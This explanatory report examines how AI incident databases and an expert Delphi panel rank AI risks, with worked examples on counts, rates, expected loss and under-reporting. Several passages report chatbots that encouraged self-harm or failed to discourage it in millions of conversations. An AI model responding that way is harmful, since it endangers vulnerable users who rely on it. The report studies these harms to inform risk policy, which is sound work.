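# Incident frequency, severity and tail risk in setting priorities among AI risks

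## What do AI incident records contain, and what is a risk priority?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some databases' definitions, nearly caused it. Since 2019, several organisations have recorded incidents in public databases, mostly from news reports, so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from past failures. The databases also provide numbers, which are scarce in debates about AI risk. Anyone can count the entries of each kind to see which harms are recorded most often, and some rankings of AI risks are based on these counts.

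It is less clear whether such a ranking should guide decisions. Suppose a database holds 400 entries from the past year on fraud with cloned voices and faked video, with an average loss of $50,000. It has no entry for an AI-assisted attack that stops a country's payment system for weeks, because nobody has yet carried one out, though a successful attack might cost $100 billion. A government has another $1 million to spend on one of these two risks. A ranking by count puts the fraud first, and would do so even on the day before the first successful attack.

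### Three databases and how an event enters them

A database's incident record is the set of events that meet its inclusion rules, so the meaning of an incident count depends on those rules.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) modelled it on the accident files of commercial aviation and a public register of software vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit a report, meaning a source document such as a news article or a court filing. Editors then decide whether to list the report as a new incident, add it to an existing one or reject it. Several reports can therefore share one incident number. At the time of McGregor's paper, incident 3 included 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8.

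The editors work from a five-question test, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the source identify an AI system, at least by type?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

To judge causation, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as near harm only if it was on course to cause harm and something outside the system stopped it. For example, it qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The threshold for harm is deliberately low. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, and each adds one to the count, just as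 the Boeing crashes do.

Atherton and McGregor also say that editors should normally leave out forecasts and thought experiments, errors that stay inside testing, and demonstrations of a security flaw that nobody has exploited. Some of this material goes into a second tier. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed the tier because reports that failed the criteria had piled up in the review queue, even though they contained some information about where harm might come from. They called these cases "issues", meaning alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The idea comes from computer security, which distinguishes a leak of private data from a web server from the known flaw in the server's software, since operators should not need to see a leak before they fix the flaw.

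Their test case was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. AIID had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using it on Palestinians, but no report of a known misidentification, so the editors had not recorded an incident. The material could at least appear in the database as an issue.

In risk analysis terms, most issues are hazards, meaning conditions or behaviours that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. AIID excludes them from its incident count. An unprecedented risk, one whose main harm has never occurred, therefore has a count of zero for that harm, regardless of whether anyone has looked for the danger or what they found. AIID could still record a failed attempt as a near harm if something outside the system stopped it and somebody reported it.

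The AIAAIC repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is older and has looser entry criteria. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Anyone can submit a case, and reviewers check it against a user guide. AIAAIC especially seeks cases with demonstrable harm and controversies to which a lack of transparency contributed, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. A public controversy can therefore qualify without the identifiable harm that AIID's editors would want. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident, under which the event must be sudden and become public.

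*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, with subjects including job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts 905 incidents in the repository in May 2024, compared with 657 in AIID.

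Software does most of the collecting and sorting for the third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". A small language model discards events that seem to involve no AI harm or danger, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most common label among its articles. The OECD says in one passage that around 10 of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day are incidents or hazards, and in another that the average is 30. The software adds new articles to an event for four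 days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate event, so a long-running story can be counted more than once.

In 2026 the OECD's monitor showed about 18,700 incidents and hazards combined. AIID's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to its May to July roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026). The OECD figure includes hazards and comes from automated daily news reading, while AIID's excludes hazards and depends on submissions and editors, so the gap does not indicate a disagreement about how much harm AI does.

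An event enters either database only after several steps, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI. A record of it has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and find it within scope. A fatal robotaxi collision easily passes all these steps. The paper's example of a harm that does not is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No journalist writes about it, no single claimant can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

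### How the MIT tracker labels the entries

AIID's entries are narrative summaries with source documents attached. Somebody must sort them into categories before using them to rank risks. The best-known attempt is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to label 1,600 AIID incidents.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, uses a language model to classify incidents in two passes. In the first, the model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms. It then assigns the incident to one of the seven risk domains in MIT's taxonomy, such as discrimination and toxicity or system failures, and to a finer subdomain. It also labels whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. In the second pass, the model rates the severity of each harm.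 It sees only a structured list of the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to misclassifications. The severity labels are rough. In spot checks, they differed from a human's rating by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents.

Severity here means how much harm one event did, rated as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. The scale builds on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy or of democratic norms. The tracker at first rated ten categories of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen, with psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation added. Each incident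 is rated in every category, and "negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that type. A near miss that hurt nobody can therefore be rated negligible, however bad the outcome would have been.

A panel of experts used an adjusted version of the scale in late 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. For deaths and money, the upper three levels had these anchors:

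| Level in the panel's version | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| 4, severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

A loss of $30 billion fits none of these levels, since level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Level 4 includes both an accident that kills 100 people and a disaster that kills 900,000, and level 5 has no upper limit. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors within a level may not match, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover, which their rubric puts at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

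The tracker's model also rates what a single past event did, while the panel rated what a whole risk might do over the next five years. According to the MIT FutureTech page on the results, each expert spread 100 points over the five levels, so "severe" in the panel's ratings is a possible outcome with a probability attached.

### Count, rate, expected loss and tail risk

People often use the word "risk" for several different quantities. The fraud and the payment attack illustrate the differences. All the figures are invented.

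The incident count is 400 for the fraud and 0 for the attack. A count doesn't show how many people were exposed to the harm. If 200 million people could have received a fraudulent call, the incident rate, which is the count divided by exposure, is 2 per million people a year. If exposure doubles the next year and the count rises to 600, the rate falls to 1.5 per million, so each person is safer even though there were more incidents. This comparison assumes that reporters and editors were equally likely to pick up a case in both years. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that a raw count mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use.

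An entry also doesn't always represent one harmed person. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in US users, or had failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The 2025 entries represented so many cases because they included composite entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

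Expected loss brings probability and severity together. It is the probability of each possible outcome times the harm of that outcome, added over all outcomes. If next year resembles the last and the record caught every case, the fraud has an expected loss of about 400 × $50,000, or $20 million. For the attack, suppose that there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a short outage that costs $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the long one that costs $100 billion:

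(0.01 × $1 billion) + (0.001 × $100 billion) = $10 million + $100 million = $110 million.

By this measure the attack is a risk more than five times as large as the fraud, although no such attack has ever happened. Ten elevenths of its expected loss come from the one outcome that is both very rare and very bad. That part is the tail risk, and analysts call losses heavy-tailed when rare extremes account for a large share of the total. The fraud consists of hundreds of small losses, so it has almost no tail risk.

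But the result depends on the probability of the long outage. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the attack's expected loss drops to $20 million, the same as the fraud's. The incident record provides a fair estimate of the fraud risk but no direct estimate of the outage probability.

### From the size of a risk to its priority

Official guidance on risk management generally starts from likelihood and impact. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that organisations must triage because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. They also cite ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. An incident count can at most inform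 the likelihood part of that calculation.

Under the ISO rule as they summarise it, the payment attack would receive about 85% of a budget split between the two risks. That is a defensible first approximation, but it equates a risk's priority with its size. Setting priorities means deciding where the next unit of money or attention should go, which also depends on how much action would reduce the risk, what the action would cost and who else is already acting.

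Suppose the government's extra million dollars would fund a system of bank warnings that cuts the year's fraud losses by 10%, saving $2 million. Spending the same million on hardening the payment system would lower the probability of each kind of outage by 1% of its current level, saving $1.1 million in expectation. The money should then go to fraud, even though it is the smaller risk. But if the banks had already spent $50 million on their own warnings and made the easiest reductions in fraud, another million might cut the losses by only 2%, or $400,000. The money should then go to the payment system, even though neither risk has changed in size.

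Incident databases were not built to record how much an action reduced a risk or what the next million in spending would achieve. The closest thing in AIID is a field for "incident responses", which are concrete actions that followed an event, such as a correction, an investigation or a lawsuit. The field can show that somebody acted, but both figures have to come from other sources.

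## Do incident counts and expert judgement put the same risks first?

Fraud is the most common category in the best-known count of AI incidents, but it did not make the top five when a panel of experts rated the same categories of risk for severity. The two rankings are not complete opposites, however, and neither is very stable.

### Which risks have the most entries

The count comes from the MIT tracker, which sorts AIID incidents into seven risk domains. On 12 August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* attributed 35% of incidents to malicious actors and 22% to AI system safety, failures and limitations, the second-largest domain. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents reported in 2025. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious domain, 329 belonged to the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also covers blackmail, plagiarism and the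 creation of humiliating or sexual images of people.

These figures were probably already out of date when they were online. If 426 incidents are 35% of the total, the total is about 1,217, but the tracker now covers 1,600. Fraud makes up about 27% of those 1,217 incidents, more than any entire domain outside malicious use. The other two malicious subdomains (cyberattacks and weapons, and disinformation and surveillance) together have only 97 incidents, or 8%.

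According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

An earlier count of the same database produced a different order. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the 869 incidents that AIID held in January 2025 into the same seven domains. Discrimination and toxicity came first with 27%, followed by system safety with 24% and malicious use with 22%. Fraud accounted for 15%.

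New entries can explain most of the change. The 22% corresponds to about 191 malicious incidents. If 57% of the roughly 350 incidents that AIID added afterwards were malicious, the total would be about 390, close to the tracker's 426. The rest of the change may be because the two projects' language models applied the labels differently.

The order changes again with a different collection of news. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset of 54,386 incidents and labelled them with a taxonomy based on MIT's. Lack of capability or robustness came first at 19.78%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 18.16%. Fraud came third at 11.75%, just ahead of false or misleading information at 11.08%.

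RiskNet finds incidents by searching news records, so it doesn't depend on people submitting reports. Zhang and colleagues began with about 683 million records and used keywords and a language model to find reports about AI risks. They kept only reports of a concrete event with an identifiable actor, an AI system and a time or place, which left 264,776. About two thirds of these came from a single licensed collection of negative Chinese news stories about AI. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied only about 2%.

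The researchers then grouped reports about the same event. When they merged all reports linked by a chain of matches, they got one "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, so they required every report in a group to match all the others. This stricter rule tends to split events, and in a test on 351 known incidents it produced 476 groups. An event with a lot of coverage may therefore count more than once.

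The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because RiskNet allows several subdomains per incident and the tracker assigns only one. In tests, the model that labelled the full dataset had an F1 score of 0.58 for subdomains. F1 penalises both missed and wrong labels, and a perfect score is 1. The score dropped to 0.37 when every subdomain had equal weight, which suggests that the model did worse on rare categories.

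With errors of that size, the 1.6-percentage-point gap between RiskNet's top two categories means little. The difference on cyberattacks and weapons is harder to dismiss, at 18% in RiskNet and no more than 8% in the tracker. Someone ranking AI risks by count would put either fraud or unreliable systems first, depending on which record they used. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to treat the counts as observations of the available media, not as exhaustive measures of harm.

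### How the expert panel rated the risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy, so its ratings are fairly easy to compare with the incident counts. To recruit their 272 experts, the researchers emailed people from their own list of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online, and approached people through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the list or through nominations, 163 completed the survey, so the other 109 or so apparently came through the form and the networks.

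Experts on the panel needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. They included risk practitioners from financial services, staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes, and national policymakers, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

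The first round took place in September 2025. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of qualified raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 93 for fraud. Two rounds of revision followed in October and November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues asked about two versions of the next five years, so the experts spread their 100 points over the five severity levels twice for each risk. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description brief and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

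The panel's headline measure is mean severity, which condenses the points into one number from 1 to 5. Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The mean is:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45.

An expert who gives 5 points to minor, 45 to substantial and 50 to severe also produces a mean severity of 3.45, but sees no chance of a catastrophe. Mean severity is therefore a poor guide to tail risk, and the panel's probabilities of catastrophe need to be examined separately.

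### The lists side by side

The table lists the five risks the panel rated most severe under business as usual, plus the two risks with the highest incident counts. Percentages in the first two columns are shares of recorded incidents. The 95% intervals in the last column show how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts.

| Risk | MIT tracker | RiskNet | Panel: mean severity | Panel: chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
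|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 1st (about 27%) | 3rd (11.75%) | 6th or lower | over 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 2nd or lower (at most 22%) | 1st (19.78%) | 6th or lower | over 5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 2nd or lower (at most 8%) | 2nd (18.16%) | joint 1st (3.49) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 2nd or lower | 7th or lower | joint 1st (3.49) | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
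| Competitive dynamics | 2nd or lower | 7th or lower | joint 1st (3.49) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Power centralization | 2nd or lower | 7th or lower | 4th (3.47) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 2nd or lower | 4th (11.08%) | 5th (3.44) | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The panel's means for the first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Moving from business as usual to pragmatic mitigations, which were only vaguely described, lowered the means by 0.36 to 0.53 points, roughly ten times that gap. The means are good reason to treat these five risks as a group near the top, but hardly any reason to rank one above another.

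The probabilities of catastrophe are further apart and produce a different order. Competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that leads to the release of unsafe systems, shares first place on mean severity but comes fourth of the five on probability of catastrophe. False information drops further. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, isn't among the five, yet its probability of catastrophe was about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information. On the panel's website, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Severity Rankings* sorts the risks by the catastrophic rating by default. But the intervals are wide, and even those for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap.

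The ranking changes again in the better-policy scenario. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, below the chances for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization, which remain at 11% or 12%. The chances for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons also fall to 12%. Experts might consider the race between developers easier to mitigate, but Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't separate this explanation from the simpler one that high ratings have more room to fall.

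Incident records and the panel's judgements agree on some points. Incidents involving false information are common in the news, and the experts rate them as severe. Cyberattacks and weapons rank near the top in both RiskNet and the panel's list, but not in the tracker's.

Even so, incident counts and expert ratings can agree on a category while reflecting different events. Saeri and colleagues point out that the cyberattacks and weapons category ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone actor misusing an off-the-shelf tool. A news report about cheap malware adds one to that category's count, while an expert rating the category may be thinking mostly of an engineered pandemic.

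Part of the disagreement also comes from the taxonomy. Fraud is a type of incident, while dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are closer to hazards, conditions that make harm more likely. If a company rushes out a product to beat a rival and the product injures somebody, a classifier that must pick one subdomain will probably file the case under lack of capability or robustness rather than competitive dynamics, even if the race was the main cause. Low counts for such categories are therefore weak evidence that experts worry about them too much.

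Fraud fell outside the top five, but the experts still gave it, like each of the other 23 risks, a more than 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic mitigations. The result for fraud also depends on the researchers' threshold for catastrophe. The pilot scale counted financial losses of $10 billion or more as catastrophic. The researchers raised this to $100 billion, partly because an estimate of the yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded $10 billion. Risks that consist of many financial losses would presumably have scored higher under the old threshold.

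The panel rated whole risks rather than single events, so a panellist could also add up all the harm from a risk over the five years. One expert on discrimination did this, estimating that unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and lending costs over $2 billion a year in total. A catastrophe in the panel's sense can therefore be a single disaster or millions of small losses that add up to $100 billion.

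### How far to trust the panel's order

The panel's ranking changes with the question asked. Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities each had about 22%. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern.

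The largest reported gap was for overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation is plausible here because emotional dependence on AI systems is a central part of the overreliance category, and none of the scale's ten types of harm was specifically for psychological harm.

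Self-selection is a more general problem, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about AI than other experts. They also rated severity only in their own fields, where their concern may be higher still. A specialist in cyberattacks knows more about them than a generalist, but may have chosen the subject because it alarmed them. Comparing risks is particularly difficult because 84 experts qualified to rate cyberattacks and weapons and 34 to rate environmental harm, and these were partly different people, so a difference in ratings could come from the raters rather than the risks.

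The scale adds uncertainty beyond the possible mismatch between its anchors. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line. Their best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, depends on that line. Some panellists also struggled with the baseline. One asked whether to rate the total harm from AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The two readings could give opposite answers for a medical algorithm that works badly for some patients but replaces a test they couldn't have afforded.

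The probabilities are averages of experts' beliefs, and nobody has checked them against observed frequencies. Estimates for cybercrime can draw on past cases. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no such history, and they disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Forecasters tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than domain experts do.

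The study doesn't settle priorities either, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how well particular mitigations work or what they cost.

These reasons alone don't justify discarding the ratings. If all the experts were too pessimistic to a similar degree, their probabilities would be too high, but the comparison between risks could still be roughly right. The comparison would be less reliable if experts on some risks exaggerated more than experts on others. A survey in which each person rates only their own fields has no good way to detect this.

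### What developers and researchers write about

To find out what experts consider important, Rao and colleagues looked at the risks that developers and researchers mention in writing, rather than using a panel. For developers, they used model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the 461,181 cards on the platform in July 2024 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no substantive information, mostly because the developer had left the template text in place. The 9,668 cards with substantive sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks. For researchers, Rao and colleagues used the 967 risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository had collected from 43 published frameworks. They compared both sets with the 869 AIID incidents.

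Developers wrote mostly about their own models' flaws. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions and system safety 37%, compared with 27% and 24% of incidents. In four other domains, the developers' share was lower than the share of incidents:

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
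| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups give too little attention to malicious use, especially fraud. The evidence is much stronger for developers, who mention malicious use less than a fifth as often as it occurs in the incident record, perhaps because a model's flaws are easier to test than the intentions of its future users. Researchers mention it only slightly less often than it occurs, at 17% against 22%. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labels on the researchers' list, 83% matched human labels, and malicious use was among the categories with the most mismatches.

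A risk's share of mentions is also a weak measure of how concerned people are about it. Rao and colleagues kept duplicates in the developers' total, so one risk section that hundreds of people copied counts hundreds of times. Similarly, a risk that ten frameworks repeat may take up ten entries in the researchers' list, whether or not any of their authors think it likely or severe.

The researchers' list supports the panel on one domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes both power centralization and competitive dynamics. This domain has 18% of the researchers' entries but only 4% of AIID's. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis as forward-looking, arguing that such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. That reasonably explains the low AIID count, but it doesn't establish how large the harms will be.

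## What can a high incident count justify?

A high incident count is harder to dismiss than a low one, which can be explained by harm that is slow, hidden or still to come. Hundreds of recorded frauds and fakes mean that people have already used AI to rob or humiliate others, whatever anyone believes about the technology's future.

### The case for frequency

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* argues that what it calls existing risks, those that have already caused real-world harm, deserve attention because they will probably persist and their effects can build up into more severe harm, for instance to democracy or the environment. NIST's framework recommends ranking risks by projected impact, which the paper estimates mainly from how often a risk causes harm and whom it harms.

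Most of the 499 incidents in the paper's dataset harmed people who had not used the AI system involved. A woman whose face appears in faked pornography gained nothing from the tool that made it, and she couldn't have protected herself by refusing to use AI. If every conceivable catastrophe took precedence over present victims like her, they might never get help, because somebody can always think of a worse one. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor quoted in TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), similarly warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

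People can also study the causes of recorded harms. Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, but Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, showed that experts can infer likely technical causes from AIID's public reports. Even a rough diagnosis can indicate where to intervene. When a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a model invented, the lawyer has also failed to check them, so either a more accurate model or a stricter court rule could prevent the next case. More accurate models would help much less across the dataset as a whole, because malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents and made-up output to only 56.

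A high incident count also lets people test a remedy. Suppose a kind of fraud occurs 400 times a year and the cases are independent of one another. Chance alone would typically move the yearly number by about 20, the square root of 400. If the number drops to 300 after banks introduce a new warning, the warning (or something else that changed that year) has probably made a difference. But if a policy cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, nobody will see the improvement in ten years of data.

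Chatbots and self-harm are a real example. OpenAI published test results on how its models responded in difficult conversations about suicide, and Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate the share of inadequate responses from ChatGPT's default model. Their estimate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had updated its models twice. These figures rely on a company's tests of its own product and on simplifying assumptions, but nobody could produce a comparable series for a harm that has never happened.

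*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting information about incidents doesn't in itself reduce risk. Somebody also has to analyse the cases and make changes based on what they find.

Many smaller losses can add up to severe harm. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses totaling $632 million, or about $144,000 per complaint. On the expert panel's scale, a loss of that average size is well below the $1 million threshold for "substantial", but the total is "severe". The total is also larger than the loss from a single $500 million AI failure, which would get far more attention.

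The true total is probably higher, because most fraud victims don't complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that rate applies here, there were about 92,000 victims. If those who didn't complain lost as much on average as those who did, the total was about $13 billion. That figure is probably too high, since people with larger losses presumably complain more often. If the victims who didn't complain lost only a tenth as much each, the total was about $1.9 billion. The 4.8% rate is also uncertain, because it comes from surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017.

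### From entries to events

The FBI figures also show how far an incident count can fall below the number of events. Mengesha and colleagues found only 21 AIID entries for 2025 on investment scams that used deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices), compared with the 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI in some way.

Such a gap depends partly on what editors count as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people, should count as one incident or many. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, or about 160,000 a day. An editor could reasonably record all of them as one incident, or record a separate incident for each victim who spoke to a journalist.

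The rest of the gap consists of events that drop out somewhere between the harm and the database. A simple model multiplies the chances of getting past each step:

expected entries = events × chance that someone notices the harm × chance that someone attributes it to AI × chance that a source publishes it × chance that the database admits it.

Each chance applies only to events that have passed the steps before it. The table compares two harms, with invented figures.

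| | Scams with a faked celebrity | Unfair loan refusals by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 50% | 10% |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 40% | 10% |
| A source publishes it | 10% | 2% |
| The database admits it | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of an entry | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected entries | 100 | 10 |

The loan refusals are ten times as common as the scams but get a tenth of the entries, so a ranking by count puts the two in the wrong order. Each scam is 100 times as likely as a loan refusal to be entered, even without an extreme bias at any one step. It is five times as likely to be noticed, then four times as likely to be blamed on AI, and then five times as likely to be published (5 × 4 × 5 = 100).

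The same reasoning applies to any two categories. In the MIT tracker, fraud has 329 entries and the other two malicious subdomains have 97 between them, a ratio of about 3.4. If a typical fraud were more than 3.4 times as likely to get an entry as a typical cyberattack or disinformation campaign, fraud would be less common than the other two combined.

Real differences in reporting rates can be much larger than a factor of 3.4. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations about self-harm with US users in 2025. AIID has 12 entries for that year, or one for every 330,000 of these conversations. For investment scams, it has one entry for every 210 complaints that mentioned AI. Even if only 4.8% of the scam victims complained, that is one entry for every 4,400 victims, so a scam was still about 75 times as likely to get an entry as a bad conversation.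 The comparison is rough because a scam victim has lost money, while most of the bad conversations presumably led to no physical injury.

Under-recording can strengthen the case for prioritizing a frequent harm. In the invented example of the fraud and the payment attack, the 400 recorded frauds cost $20 million, and the attack had an expected loss of $110 million. If the database contained only one in ten frauds, the total cost of fraud would be $200 million, making it the larger risk.

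An incident count is best used as a minimum, as Mengesha and colleagues use it, because the true number of cases can't be lower than the number on record. But analysts first need to remove entries that aren't separate cases. In the OECD's monitor, a language model found 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025. Three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles that described a general pattern.

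### Growth in use

A count can also rise simply because people use AI more, even while the rate of harm falls. Driverless cars are the clearest case, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reported crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million miles, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

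The crash figures are fairly reliable, although two companies may report the same crash. The mileage is less certain because an industry association's estimates ended in May 2025. The researchers estimated the rest of the year from the mileage milestones and approximate market share of Waymo, the largest operator. After allowing for errors in both figures, they still estimated a 91% probability that use had grown while the crash rate had fallen.

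Their chatbot estimates show the same pattern but rest on weaker data. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all the main chatbots and estimated that US users had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about a third. The probability that use had grown while the rate had fallen was only 59%. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for the role-playing chatbots popular with teenagers.

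A falling rate is good evidence that safeguards are working, but it doesn't make the risk a lower priority. About 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024, and a health ministry should care about that increase. For driverless cars, the count may instead overstate the harm. If the cars replaced human drivers who would have crashed more often, they could have reduced harm overall, and neither the count nor the rate would show it.

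Incident counts can show whether a harm is becoming more common even if a database misses most cases, provided it records the same share each year. If it records 1% of cases in both years, the count doubles when the number of cases doubles, and nobody needs to know the percentage. Counts are less reliable for ranking different harms in the same year, because each harm has a different chance of being recorded. Even for a single harm, the share recorded may change over time. Booth reports that AI incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the increase to greater media scrutiny.

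Exposure is also hardest to measure for fraud, the harm with the most entries in the tracker. Drivers' exposure can be measured in logged miles, but fraudsters don't disclose their attempts, and people rarely report failed scams. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempted deepfake investment scams were growing faster than losses, but the data were too poor to determine whether harm per attempt was rising or falling. Their method also failed for cyberattacks on large financial companies. Someone who prioritizes fraud because of its incident count can't yet tell whether scams are becoming more effective or only more numerous.

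### Which harms the record favours

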